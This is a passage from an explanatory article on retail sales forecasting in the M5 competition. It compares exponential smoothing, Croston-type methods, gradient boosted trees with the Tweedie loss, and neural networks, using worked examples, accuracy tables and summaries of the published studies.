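The other remedy is to score forecasts by what they cost the retailer. Walmart did not supply its holding costs, delivery schedules or losses from empty shelves, which Makridakis and colleagues list among the limitations of the contest. Later researchers have used simulations instead. *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025) used the M5 sales to simulate a store that regularly tops its stock up to a target level, and calculated the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales. Accuracy mattered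 most when holding stock cost at least as much as losing sales. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not always the best choice, especially for intermittent products and for stores that review their stock often and receive deliveries quickly.

That describes much of a supermarket, since most products in M5 sell intermittently and running out of stock can cost more than holding it. *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?* (Theodorou and Spiliotis, 2023), which reports an earlier simulation on the same data, found that more accurate forecasts generally lowered inventory costs, and that choosing a better rule for when and how much to reorder could lower them further.

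## The case for statistical methods

Advocates of statistical methods argue that a small gain in accuracy may never change what a store orders, so a retailer has good reason to begin with the forecasting method that costs least to run and is easiest to check. They add that planners can explain the forecasts statistical methods produce, and that for decades more complex methods mostly failed to beat them.

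### The record before M5

In 1982, M1 tested 15 forecasting methods and nine variations of them on 1,001 series. The first conclusion on the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition* page is that complex or statistically sophisticated methods do not necessarily forecast better than simpler ones. M2 added expert forecasters who also had information about what was driving the series, and M3 used 3,003 series and added neural networks. The conclusions hardly changed, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page.

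Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, calculated the advantage of simple methods in the first three M competitions. In M1, two very simple methods (simple exponential smoothing and repeating the last value, both applied after removing the seasonal pattern) had an average percentage error 34% lower than that of the 16 more complex methods. In M2, a similar pair beat seven more complex methods by 27%. In M3, the advantage was just under 1%.

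Green and Armstrong think the margin shrank because contestants had learned from M1 and M2 and entered fewer of the complex methods that had failed badly. That is plausible, but M3 is then evidence that complexity did not help, and hardly evidence that it hurt. The percentages also compare a few good simple methods with the average of all the complex ones, and no company would pick a complex method at random. Formal tests in *The M3 Competition* (2005) showed that the methods differed significantly in accuracy, so the choice among them still mattered.

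Green and Armstrong also looked beyond the M competitions, collecting 97 comparisons from 32 papers. In 81 of them, the simple method did about as well as the complex one or better. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average. They call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand and explain it, however many variables it has, so averaging several forecasts counts as simple. They argue that such methods let users spot mistakes, missing variables and even fraud. They suspect that complex methods stay popular because journals favour them and because clients are reassured by methods they don't understand.

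They call their estimates crude because the studies define simplicity differently. They also judged for themselves which method in each study was simple, although they published their ratings.

Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022), in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, compare the M5 results with Green and Armstrong's strongest claim, that "complexity harms accuracy". M5 contradicts this claim, since the winner, who built 220 tree models and averaged six of them for each series, beat ES_bu by a wide margin. M5 gives much more support to the more modest claim that simple methods are hard to beat, since ES_bu beat about 92% of the teams. Alroomi and colleagues suggest that the machine-learning victory may not happen again. Most of the 17 forecasting experts who answered their survey did not think the victory was a coincidence, though many attributed it to the particular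 data set.

### How exponential smoothing and ARIMA produce a forecast

Exponential smoothing with a weekly season keeps eight running numbers for each series. One is the level, $\ell_t$, which is the current average of daily sales. The other seven are seasonal effects, $s_t$, one for each day of the week, which measure how far that day usually lies above or below the level. Each new day of sales $y_t$ updates the level and that weekday's effect:

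$$\ell_t = \alpha\,(y_t - s_{t-7}) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

$$s_t = \gamma\,(y_t - \ell_{t-1}) + (1-\gamma)\,s_{t-7}$$

The forecast for a future day is the latest level plus the latest effect for that weekday. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ lie between 0 and 1, and the software chooses the values that would have given the smallest errors on past data.

Suppose a product has a level of 10 and a Saturday effect of +4, and it sells 18 units on Saturday. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the new level is 0.2 × (18 − 4) + 0.8 × 10 = 10.8. The new Saturday effect is 0.1 × (18 − 10) + 0.9 × 4 = 4.4. The forecast for next Saturday is therefore 10.8 + 4.4 = 15.2, and a planner can work through the calculation on paper to see why.

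Other versions add a trend, which can continue in a straight line or flatten out over time. Forecasters call the flattening kind a damped trend, and it usually does better, because straight-line trends tend to give forecasts that are too high far ahead. Effects can also multiply the level instead of adding to it, so that Saturday sales are 40% above average and not 4 units above. Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022), in *Wielding Occam's razor*, count 30 versions in all. Software usually fits several to each series and keeps the one with the best value of an information criterion, such as Akaike's:

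$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\log L$$

Here $L$ measures how well the version fits past sales, $k$ is its number of parameters, and a lower score is better. A version with more parameters has to fit clearly better to be chosen.

ARIMA usually starts by replacing the series with its day-to-day changes, $w_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$, which removes any drift. It then predicts each change from recent changes and recent forecast errors. With one of each, the model is

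$$w_t = \phi\, w_{t-1} + \theta\, e_{t-1} + e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the error on day $t$, and $\phi$ and $\theta$ are numbers estimated from the data. Seasonal versions also use the change and the error from the same day a week earlier. There is no limit to the number of terms, and in the 1970s many econometricians thought ARIMA the best method available because nothing else fitted past data so closely. It did less well on future data, because the larger models had fitted noise.

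### Croston's method for products that rarely sell

Simple exponential smoothing is poorly suited to products that have no sales on most days. Its forecast jumps after every sale and then falls each day until the next one, so it is highest just after a purchase.

Croston's method, from 1972, splits the series in two. It smooths the size of each sale, $z$, and separately the number of days between sales, $p$. Both change only on days with a sale, and the forecast is the ratio

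$$\hat{y} = \frac{\hat{z}}{\hat{p}}$$

If a product sells 3 units every third day, the smoothed size is 3, the smoothed interval is 3 days, and the forecast is 3/3 = 1 unit a day.

Croston's method divides by an estimated interval between sales, which biases its forecasts upward when that estimate varies. If a product sells 3 units every three days on average, but irregularly, the smoothed interval might be 2 days half the time and 4 days the other half. The forecasts are then 3/2 = 1.5 and 3/4 = 0.75 units per day, which average 1.125, although the true rate is 1. The Syntetos-Boylan approximation corrects for this by multiplying the forecast by $1 - \alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the weight used to smooth the intervals. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a forecast of 1 becomes 0.95. This is slightly too low for a perfectly regular product, whose forecast had no bias to correct, but real sales are irregular,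 and for them the correction usually helps.

Croston's method also has trouble with products that customers stop buying. It updates only when something sells, so in the example the forecast would stay at 1 unit a day forever. The Teunter-Syntetos-Babai method replaces the interval between sales with the probability of a sale, which it updates every day. With a smoothing weight of 0.1, that probability falls from one third to about 0.017 after 28 days without a sale, and the forecast falls to 0.05 units a day.

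Two other methods reduce the number of zeros by adding up sales over several days. ADIDA groups the days into blocks as long as the average gap between sales, smooths the block totals and converts the result back to a daily forecast. iMAPA does this for several block lengths and averages the results.

### How the statistical benchmarks scored in M5

Makridakis and colleagues ran all these methods as benchmarks. The top-down versions split the company total by each product's share of sales over the last 28 days.

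| Method | Level 1 (company) | Level 9 (store and department) | Level 12 (product and store) | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, bottom-up (ES_bu) | 0.426 | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.671 |
| Exponential smoothing, top-down | 0.470 | 0.801 | 0.915 | 0.720 |
| ARIMA, top-down | 0.615 | 0.856 | 0.910 | 0.796 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.560 | 0.888 | 1.176 | 0.847 |
| ARIMA, bottom-up | 0.829 | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.908 |
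| ADIDA | 0.902 | 0.982 | 0.922 | 0.955 |
| Croston | 0.900 | 0.983 | 0.926 | 0.957 |
| Syntetos-Boylan | 0.902 | 0.983 | 0.919 | 0.957 |
| iMAPA | 0.909 | 0.986 | 0.925 | 0.960 |
| Teunter-Syntetos-Babai | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.928 | 0.961 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 0.921 | 0.994 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| *Winning team* | *0.199* | *0.573* | *0.884* | *0.520* |

The specialist methods for intermittent sales did poorly overall, at about 0.96, although most product-store series have frequent zeros. They forecast the same sales for every day of the week, which hardly matters for a product that sells twice a week but makes forecasts for a whole store much less accurate. Even the seasonal naive forecast is 38% better than Croston's method at level 1, though it is 27% worse at level 12.

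At level 12, the specialist methods are only slightly less accurate than the winner. Croston's method scores 0.926, within 5% of the winner's 0.884, and the Syntetos-Boylan correction improves this to 0.919. But ES_bu scores 0.915 without any special treatment of zeros, and the top-down forecast gets the same score without fitting a model to any individual product. Accuracy at this level depends almost entirely on knowing roughly how much a product has sold lately, and the method used to estimate this makes little difference.

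The standard machine-learning methods did not beat ES_bu. The organisers' benchmarks included two small neural networks and two random forests (averages of many decision trees), which scored between 0.961 and 1.065. The teams that did beat ES_bu put much more work into their models. Of the 24 benchmarks, only two ranked ahead of ES_bu when every series counted equally, and both were combinations of forecasts.

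### Why adding up noisy forecasts works

It may seem odd that the best benchmark forecasts 30,490 noisy series and adds them up, when it could forecast the smooth total directly. The arithmetic of exponential smoothing explains most of it. If all the series use the same weight $\alpha$, summing the level equation over the series $i$ gives

$$\sum_i \ell_{i,t} = \alpha \sum_i (y_{i,t} - s_{i,t-7}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_i \ell_{i,t-1}$$

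This is the rule for the level of total sales, and the seasonal effects add up in the same way. With equal smoothing weights and matching starting values, the 30,490 forecasts would add up to exactly the forecast from smoothing the total, so noise in the individual series would not make the summed forecast any less accurate.

Noise makes each product's weekly pattern hard to see, but independent errors mostly cancel when products are added together. Suppose a product sells 1 unit a day with a standard deviation of 1, and 0.3 units more on Saturdays. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the estimate of its Saturday effect has a standard error of about 0.23, almost as large as the effect. Across 10,000 such products with independent errors, the Saturday effects add up to 3,000 units, and the standard error of the sum is only 23. Errors that many products share do not cancel, and ES_bu makes many such errors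 because it has no information about holidays or SNAP days.

ES_bu also has a lower error than the top-down version (0.671 against 0.720). The gap at level 1 comes from one series in one month and could be due to chance. At the store and department levels, ES_bu's error is about 13% lower because a top-down forecast gives every store and department the same weekly pattern, while ES_bu lets food and hobby items follow their own.

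Adding up ARIMA's product forecasts gives a worse result at level 1 than forecasting from the top down, with a score of 0.829 against 0.615. The automatic selection was probably run on one noisy product at a time and often left out the weekly pattern because it was too weak to justify extra parameters. If the pattern is missing from most product forecasts, it largely disappears from the total.

### What frugal forecasting saves

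Petropoulos and colleagues extend the argument for simplicity to the choice among statistical models. They used 50,045 monthly series from M1, M3 and M4 to test whether software needs to try so many model versions. They measured the computing time per series and the mean absolute error divided by the past error of the seasonal naive forecast.

| Method | Scaled error | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|
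| Exponential smoothing, choosing from 19 versions | 1.046 | 1.268 |
| Exponential smoothing, choosing from 8 versions | 0.942 | 0.365 |
| ARIMA, up to 4 terms | 0.931 | 4.281 |
| ARIMA, up to 8 terms | 0.941 | 255.347 |
| LightGBM, one model for all series | 0.921 | 7.724 |

The smaller set of exponential smoothing versions was faster and more accurate than the larger set. Most of the larger set's extra error came from versions with multiplicative trends, whose forecasts sometimes became extremely large, so even a simple family of methods needs some versions removed. LightGBM was the most accurate, but its error was only 2.2% lower than that of the eight-version method, and it took 21 times as long.

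They then compared exponential smoothing with a simplified copy of the winning LightGBM solution on the M5 data. They forecast 28,298 product-store series over 13 successive 28-day windows, a full year, and weighted every series equally. LightGBM had an average RMSSE of 0.717. Exponential smoothing scored 0.713 when it could choose from six versions and 0.714 with four. The four-version method took 0.416 seconds per series, and LightGBM took 0.710.

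This comparison is the best evidence for statistical methods at the level where stores reorder, because it covers a whole year rather than one month. However, several design choices favoured exponential smoothing. The LightGBM copy used only half of the winner's models, and Petropoulos and colleagues do not list prices among its inputs. They also left out series with less than two years of data, and a model trained on all products helps most when a product has little history. The comparison does not cover levels 1 to 9, where the winner gained most of his margin over ES_bu.

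Petropoulos and colleagues estimate what the computing time would cost a retailer with 5,000 stores and 200,000 products in each, or a billion series. At $0.05 per processor-hour, one round of forecasts would cost $9,850 with LightGBM and $5,800 with the four-version method. The four-version method would therefore save $210,600 a year on weekly forecasts and almost $1.5 million on daily ones.

Spread over a billion series, even the larger sum is only about 0.15 cents per series per year. If a lost sale costs the store 50 cents, LightGBM would recover the cost of its extra computing by preventing one lost sale a year for about every 340 series. Computing cost therefore decides the choice between the two methods only where they are about equally accurate, as they were in this test. It matters more in online retail, where Petropoulos and colleagues assume 40 billion combinations of product and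 postcode. Many of these must sell so rarely that a better forecast could hardly earn back even 0.15 cents a year.

Upkeep is probably the larger expense, though none of these studies measures it. People have to build a tree model's inputs, test the model and repair it when a data feed changes. Kolassa advises companies thinking of hiring data scientists to compare their results first with simple benchmarks, which cost a fraction as much to set up. Petropoulos and colleagues cite an account of forecasting at the American retailer Target that recommends accepting slightly worse forecasts in exchange for lower computing costs and models that staff can explain. Makridakis and colleagues expect retailers to adopt machine learning, but only if the software works without special tuning, runs at a reasonable cost and fits in with the company's other systems. Otherwise, they expect companies to use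 the best benchmarks.

### One model in place of thousands

Supporters of global models argue that these are easier to maintain than statistical methods. ES_bu is easy to explain for one product, but it consists of 30,490 separately fitted models, while a retailer using global models has only one or a few to maintain. Most of the computation for a global model is in training, so if a retailer can train it once and use it for months, statistical methods lose much of their computational advantage.

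Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested how long such models stay accurate. He used five neural networks, four kinds of tree model and a linear regression. The data were the 28,298 M5 series that Petropoulos and colleagues used and, from the 2024 VN1 contest, weekly sales of 15,053 products from 46 mostly online retailers. The random forest and one neural network were so slow that he ran them only on the VN1 data.

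For M5, he forecast 28 days ahead from a starting point that moved forward one day at a time through a test year. He retrained each model at one of ten intervals, from every 7 days to never during the year. Between retrainings, the model produced new forecasts each day with the same parameters.

On M5, the accuracy of the point forecasts hardly depended on how often the models were retrained. The differences were not statistically significant, and most models lost less than 5% in accuracy even without any retraining. CatBoost, a tree model, was the exception. On the VN1 data, retraining less often than every week improved accuracy. Uncertainty forecasts were more sensitive to less frequent retraining, becoming up to 5% or 6% worse on M5, but retraining once a month was still about as good as once a week.

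Retraining every two weeks instead of every week nearly halved computing time, and retraining monthly often cut it by about 75%. Neural networks saved less on the daily M5 data, where their computing time levelled off at about half. For a retailer the size of Walmart, Zanotti estimates an average cost of about $750,000 with weekly retraining and about $250,000 with no retraining. He concedes that such a company may consider these sums negligible.

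These results weaken Petropoulos and colleagues' estimate of annual savings, which assumes that the retailer trains LightGBM from scratch for every round of forecasts. They do not show that a global model is cheaper than exponential smoothing, because Zanotti tested no local methods and assumed a different price for computing. He also points out that demand in both data sets was fairly stable, and that a model might lose accuracy much faster after a sudden change in what people buy. Retailers can also save money by updating exponential smoothing models less often, which Spiliotis and Petropoulos found in earlier work does not make the forecasts less accurate.

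## The case for gradient boosted trees

Trees took four of the top five places in M5, though statistical methods may need less computation and be easier to explain. Makridakis and colleagues learned the methods of about a dozen other teams in the top 50, and nearly all had used much the same approach as the winner. The exceptions used LightGBM alongside another method, such as a pooled regression or a neural network. Supporters of trees argue that they suit retail data unusually well, and that someone with a few weeks to build a forecasting system is more likely to succeed with trees than with neural networks.

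### Turning sales histories into a table

Gradient boosting predicts one column of a table from the others and has no built-in way of handling time, so a forecaster first has to turn the sales histories into a table. Bojer (2022), in *Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods*, calls this approach regression-based machine learning, as opposed to neural networks that process the raw series directly. In M5 the table has one row for each product, store and day, or about 59 million rows, and fewer if the forecaster drops the days before a product first went on sale. The column to predict is that day's sales, and the other columns hold whatever the forecaster thinks might help.

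The GitHub page *kaggle m5* lists the columns of one entry that finished in the top 3%. They include the store and department, the weekday and month, whether it is a SNAP day, days since the product first sold in that store, and the price relative to one and two weeks earlier. Several summarise past sales, such as the averages over the last 7, 14 and 28 days and the long-term average for each weekday. Another gives the usual change in the product's sales around each holiday.

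The model treats each row of the table separately. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks* (2023), by a team that finished in the gold-medal range in both tracks, describes the task as predicting a single day's sales from that day's row. The model has only the information in that row's columns, so it can't distinguish a product with rising sales from one with steady sales unless the columns show the rise, for example through a 7-day average and a 28-day average.

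### One step of boosting

*Dispersion Modeling in Zero-inflated Tweedie Models* (2024), a paper on insurance claims that uses LightGBM, describes the standard boosting procedure. The software starts with the same forecast for every row, then corrects it with one small tree after another, often thousands of them.

Here are six invented rows, with a starting forecast of 3, the average of the sales column.

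| Row | Average daily sales, last 28 days | Saturday | Price against last month | Sales | Error of first forecast | Forecast after one tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | no | 100% | 0 | −3 | 2.8 |
| B | 0.9 | yes | 100% | 1 | −2 | 2.8 |
| C | 1.1 | no | 90% | 2 | −1 | 2.8 |
| D | 3.8 | no | 100% | 4 | +1 | 3.2 |
| E | 4.2 | yes | 100% | 7 | +4 | 3.2 |
| F | 4.0 | no | 90% | 4 | +1 | 3.2 |

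The squared errors sum to 32. Suppose each tree can split the rows only once. The software tries every column and every cut-off, and predicts the average error in each of the two resulting groups. Splitting on Saturday would reduce the sum to 29, and splitting on price would leave it at 32. Splitting on whether average sales exceed 2 would reduce it to 8, so the software chooses that split. The average error is −2 for rows A to C and +2 for rows D to F.

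Adding the whole correction would give forecasts of 1 and 5. In practice the software adds only a fraction, called the learning rate, because each tree fits some noise along with the pattern. With a learning rate of 0.1, the forecasts become 2.8 and 3.2, and the sum of squared errors falls to 27.4. The software then fits the second tree to the remaining errors, which are −2.8, −1.8, −0.8, +0.8, +3.8 and +0.8.

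A tree with two questions could then split the faster sellers by whether the day is a Saturday, putting row E alone in a group with a correction of +4. The forecast would include a Saturday effect for fast sellers only, which no one had to specify in advance. A linear regression would need a separate column for that combination.

Trees are worse at following growth. If no product in the training data averaged more than 60 units a day, a product that now averages 90 falls into the same group as one that averages 60, and its forecast stops rising. Forecasters can compensate by adding columns or corrections. Anderer, the runner-up, used a neural network to adjust his tree forecasts for the trend.

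### The Tweedie loss

The example used squared error, which gives most influence to products that sell in large numbers, because their errors are the largest. The first, third and fourth entries all trained with versions of the Tweedie loss instead. Damato, Azzimonti and Corani (2025), in *Intermittent time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood*, give the formula for one row with actual sales $y$ and forecast $\mu$:

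$$L(\mu; y) = -\,y\,\frac{\mu^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho} + \frac{\mu^{2-\rho}}{2-\rho}, \qquad 1<\rho<2$$

The forecaster chooses the power $\rho$. To find the best single forecast for $n$ rows, differentiate with respect to $\mu$ and add up:

$$\frac{dL}{d\mu} = -y\mu^{-\rho}+\mu^{1-\rho} = \frac{\mu-y}{\mu^{\rho}}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mu-y_i}{\mu^{\rho}} = \frac{n\mu-\sum_i y_i}{\mu^{\rho}}$$

The sum is negative when $\mu$ is below the mean of the $y_i$, zero when $\mu$ equals it, and positive when $\mu$ is above it. The best constant forecast is therefore the mean, which is also the forecast that scores best on the M5 accuracy measure.

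For the earlier product that sells 4 units on one day in four, absolute error favours a forecast of zero. With $\rho = 1.5$, the average Tweedie loss is 4.00 for a forecast of 1, and 4.24 for a forecast of either 0.5 or 2. The loss grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero, because of the one day with sales.

The Tweedie loss also gives a miss of a given size less weight for fast sellers than for slow ones. The slope of squared error is proportional to $\mu - y$, and the Tweedie loss divides this by $\mu^{\rho}$. With $\rho = 1.5$, a miss of 10 units on a forecast of 100 has a slope of 0.01, while a miss of 1 unit on a forecast of 1 has a slope of 1. This makes sense if sales of fast sellers vary more, because a given miss is then weaker evidence that the forecast was wrong.

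The Tweedie distribution behind the loss makes exactly that assumption, with a variance of $\phi\mu^{\rho}$, where $\phi$ measures dispersion. For $\rho$ between 1 and 2 it describes a random number of purchases, each of a random size, so a day can have no purchases at all. The probability of such a day is

$$P(Y=0)=\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^{2-\rho}}{\phi\,(2-\rho)}\right)$$

With $\rho = 1.5$ and $\phi = 2$, a product that averages 4 units a day sells nothing on 14% of days, compared with 37% for a product that averages 1 unit and 61% for one that averages a quarter of a unit. The same formula can therefore describe both a popular milk and a toy that rarely sells, which is useful for a model trained on both.

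Boosting with a Tweedie loss usually predicts the logarithm of average sales, as *Zero-Inflated Tweedie Boosted Trees with CatBoost for Insurance Loss Analytics* (2024) explains. Forecasts therefore can't be negative, and each tree multiplies the forecast instead of adding to it. A tree that adds 0.1 to the logarithm raises the forecast by about 10.5%, whether the product sells one unit a week or forty a day.

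The fit is not perfect. In *Tweedie Gradient Boosting for Extremely Unbalanced Zero-inflated Data*, Zhou, Qian and Yang (2018) note that insurance data can have even more zeros than the Tweedie distribution allows, and they add a separate probability of zero. Damato and colleagues point out that the loss used in M5 drops part of the distribution's formula, which removes the second peak and shortens the tail. The dropped part does not contain $\mu$, so with constant dispersion the best point forecast stays the same, but the omission matters to anyone who needs the whole distribution.

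### Recursive and direct forecasts

Yesterday's sales help to predict today's, but a team forecasting 28 days ahead has the previous day's sales only for the first day. A recursive model uses its own forecasts in place of the missing sales, while a direct model uses only sales from before the forecast period.

Bojer describes several kinds of direct forecasting. One trains a separate model for each day ahead. Another trains one model per week, so the first week's model can use sales from seven days earlier and the fourth week's can use sales from 28 days earlier. The simplest is a single model that uses sales only from at least 28 days before the day being forecast, so it ignores more recent sales that are available for the first three weeks.

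Recursive forecasting uses the latest data but can compound its own errors. If sales are flat but a model forecasts each day at 1% above the previous day's figure, its forecast for day 28 is $1.01^{28}$, or about 1.32, times the correct level. If thousands of products share this drift, adding up their forecasts does not cancel the error.

At the product-store level, Ma and Fildes's recursive model was more accurate than their direct model in all five of their test windows, by between 0.6% and 3.3%. They found this interesting because critics of the recursive strategy had warned about errors accumulating over long horizons.

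For the company total, neither strategy was reliable. In the validation window, the recursive model scored 0.213 and the direct model 0.565. In the test window, the recursive model scored 0.537 and the direct model 0.188.

### The winning entry

Im used both strategies, recursive and direct, and averaged their forecasts. (His name is spelled YeonJun In on his own paper and on the University of Nicosia's *M5 conference* page, which also lists his university, Kyung Hee.) He trained one LightGBM model for each of the 10 stores, one for each of the 30 combinations of store and category, and one for each of the 70 combinations of store and department. Each had a recursive and a direct version, for a total of 220 models. The final forecast for a carton of milk in a Dallas store was therefore the plain average of six forecasts: two from the models for that store, two from the models for its food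 sales, and two from the models for its sales in the milk's department.

All the models used the Tweedie loss. Their inputs covered product and store identifiers, the calendar, special events, SNAP days, prices and past sales. Im did not use early stopping, a method that stops adding trees when the error on held-out data stops falling.

*Transfer learning for hierarchical forecasting* (Wellens, Udenio and Boute, 2021) reports that Im made only minor changes to a recursive store-level model that another contestant had published on Kaggle. The entry still needed a lot of computing. Its models, nearly all with the same settings, had 3,000 trees each and 660,000 in total, and one store-level model took 10 to 20 minutes to train on a server costing about €11,000.

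*Simple averaging of direct and recursive forecasts via partial pooling* (In and Jung, 2022) attributes the result to complementary strengths of direct and recursive forecasts. Ma and Fildes reran Im's code and also scored each of the six parts separately, so this explanation can be checked. The table gives the WRMSSE over all twelve levels.

| Models | 1–28 February | 29 February–27 March | 28 March–24 April | 25 April–22 May | 23 May–19 June (test) | Mean |
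|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, per store | 0.620 | 0.686 | 0.645 | 0.474 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| Recursive, per store and category | 0.580 | 0.647 | 0.612 | 0.513 | 0.579 | 0.586 |
| Recursive, per store and department | 0.577 | 0.626 | 0.564 | 0.569 | 0.548 | 0.577 |
| Direct, per store | 0.739 | 0.728 | 0.553 | 0.773 | 0.525 | 0.664 |
| Direct, per store and category | 0.798 | 0.779 | 0.593 | 0.757 | 0.547 | 0.695 |
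| Direct, per store and department | 0.824 | 0.779 | 0.623 | 0.852 | 0.599 | 0.735 |
| Average of all six | 0.617 | 0.632 | 0.518 | 0.634 | 0.518 | 0.584 |

The average was about 10% better than a typical part, and in the test window it beat all six because their errors partly cancelled. For the company total in that window, the six parts scored 0.331 on average but their combined forecast scored 0.201, so some parts must have been too high when others were too low. In the validation window, the parts averaged 0.558 and the combination scored 0.540. Nearly all of them were wrong in the same direction, so averaging helped little.

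Im chose his final method by the mean and standard deviation of its errors in the four windows before the test. In the rerun, both criteria favour the recursive store-department models, which had a lower mean than the full average (0.584 against 0.600) and a much smaller standard deviation. They scored 0.548 in the test window, which would have put Im about eleventh. His own figures may have differed from the rerun's, and averaging several models is sensible when none has a long record. But the scores before the test did not clearly favour the entry that won.

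Ma and Fildes found that bottom-level forecasts, for single products in single stores, were most accurate on average when one model was trained on all the series, and became less accurate as the data was split into smaller groups. The differences were only about 1%. At the upper levels, the ranking of these approaches was inconsistent, and the recursive models for small groups often did better than those for whole stores.

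### The fourth and fifth entries

Masanori Miyahara, who came fourth as monsaraida, used 40 models instead of 220. He trained four direct models for each store, one for each week of the forecast period, with the Tweedie loss and columns similar to Im's. He did not tune the training settings, and his score was only 3% worse than the winner's.

Alan Lahoud, who came fifth, trained only seven models, one for each department across all ten stores. They were recursive and used the Poisson loss, whose slope is the Tweedie slope with $\rho = 1$, so minimizing it also estimates the mean. For each store and department, he then multiplied the product forecasts by whatever number made their average equal to average sales over the previous 28 days. If a department in one store had sold 1,000 units a day and the models predicted 900, every product forecast in it rose by 11%.

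This correction removes the drift that recursive models can build up, but it also removes any real growth or seasonal change from one month to the next. Like exponential smoothing, it starts from the recent level of sales. Ma and Fildes see no consistent evidence that the adjustment helped, because the upper-level accuracy of such models varied so much from window to window. Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting with trees*, see the need for such corrections as a sign that the model is flawed, but admit that the corrections are "surprisingly hard to beat" in practice.

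### Cross-validation

All these choices depended on cross-validation, or tests on past data. In the usual version for time series, a team hides the last 28 days, trains on everything before them, forecasts the hidden days and scores the result. It then moves back 28 days and repeats the test. Im and Anderer each used four test windows, Miyahara five and the third-placed team fourteen.

Lahoud instead validated his models on 500 randomly chosen days. This is easier than real forecasting, because the training data include the days just before and just after most of the validation days. Early stopping may then end training too late, since a model that has memorised the neighbouring days still scores well.

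Input features can also cause leaks. For example, a product's average sales over the whole history includes the hidden days, so a model that uses this average has information about the sales it is supposed to predict. Januschowski and colleagues say that participants stressed the importance of cross-validation, and warn that data scientists in general understand it less well than forecasters do.

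Even careful tests on four windows give only a rough estimate of accuracy. The mean score of Im's full average across his four windows has an estimated standard error of about 0.028, which is larger than the 0.016 gap between first and fifth place. Using fourteen windows would roughly halve the standard error, but it would take much more computing and rely on older sales.

Teams also had to decide what to submit after testing their models. Retraining on the newest data uses the most information, but Bojer points out that the retrained model is untested. Some Kaggle contestants avoid this problem by submitting the average forecast of the models they have already tested.

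### Why trees did so well

Januschowski and colleagues, nearly all of them researchers at Amazon, write that the success of trees surprised them because they had considered deep learning the best approach for data like Walmart's. Their explanation is mostly practical. Contestants could use tree software as a black box and spend their time on features, validation and averaging. Contestants can also easily share useful features, while moving a component from one neural network to another is often difficult.

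The default settings of LightGBM and XGBoost are good enough that a first attempt is often competitive. Januschowski and colleagues mention an entry that finished 59th using LightGBM with very little feature engineering. They write that neural networks come in many designs whose default settings may give disappointing results, and that little of what a contestant learns from tuning one design carries over to another.

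Trees also don't need scaled inputs. A tree splits rows by whether a value lies above or below a cut-off, so multiplying a whole column by 100 moves the cut-off and changes nothing else. Neural networks are often highly sensitive to scale, and the mixture of zeros and large numbers in past sales makes the problem worse. Scaling each product separately does affect trees, and the leading teams made such changes. For example, dividing a price by that product's usual price changes the order of the rows and shows whether the product is on offer.

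Missing values also cause little trouble, because the software can send them down their own branch. *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025) found that tree models trained on separate groups of series, without filling the gaps, were consistently more accurate than three modern neural networks. Filling the gaps with advanced methods helped the networks, but they were still less accurate than the trees.

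LightGBM offered the Tweedie loss, but none of the neural forecasting packages had it at the time, so the third-placed team had to write its own version. Januschowski and colleagues say contestants found the loss particularly effective, though they do not measure the gain.

Finally, trees train faster than neural networks, so a contestant can try more ideas. Training them can still be expensive for a large retailer. Wellens and colleagues estimate that a chain with 1,000 stores and 100,000 products in each would spend about $686,000 a year to retrain an ensemble like Im's every two weeks. They cut the training time of his recursive store models by about a quarter, with similar accuracy, by training one set of trees per state, keeping its splits, and recalculating only the predicted values from each store's last year of sales. Skipping the recalculation saved about 70% of the training time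 and made the forecasts about 5% less accurate.

### How far the explanation goes

Most of these reasons explain why so many contestants chose trees and got good results quickly, but they are weaker evidence of which method would be more accurate after a year of work by specialists. Januschowski and colleagues make the same distinction. They expect the largest future gains to come from changes to the models, and they think neural networks can be very competitive in expert hands. None of the top M5 teams reported changing the tree software, whereas the winner of M4 wrote a highly customised model and won by a large margin.

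Januschowski and colleagues say that large operations such as Amazon's benefit from custom neural networks, while trees are particularly attractive for smaller ones that need a working system soon. Amazon's history fits this view. In the early 2010s, its retail forecasters used random forests, another tree method, for their hardest problem, which was predicting demand for products with little or no sales history. By 2021, after what Januschowski and colleagues describe as intense research, deep learning had become the main approach in its operational forecasting.

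The number of tree models near the top of the ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks. Since the organisers know the methods of only a few teams, nobody can compare LightGBM's success rate with that of other methods. The public notebooks focused on LightGBM, and many teams that used it must have finished far down the list. Bojer notes that contestants had very uneven results with both LightGBM and neural networks, and suspects that something other than the model explains the difference. He recommends ablation testing, which means removing or replacing one component of a winning method at a time and measuring the effect.

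## The case for neural networks

The third-place entry in M5 used only neural networks, and it forecast individual products more accurately than the winner. It is the only entry of its kind that the organisers were able to describe, so most of the evidence for neural networks within M5 comes from one team.

Supporters also argue that a network can take in the raw sequence of daily sales and form its own summaries, so nobody has to build them by hand as for a tree model. It can also output all 28 days of a forecast at once, while a standard tree model predicts one number per row. Networks also train on small batches of data. Januschowski and colleagues note that trees may need all the data in memory, and a full M5 table of 59 million rows and 100 columns would take about 24 gigabytes.

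### DeepAR

Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, describe a network that they developed at Amazon for problems such as retail demand. DeepAR is a recurrent network, which processes a series one day at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarises the series so far:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1},\; y_{t-1},\; x_t)$$

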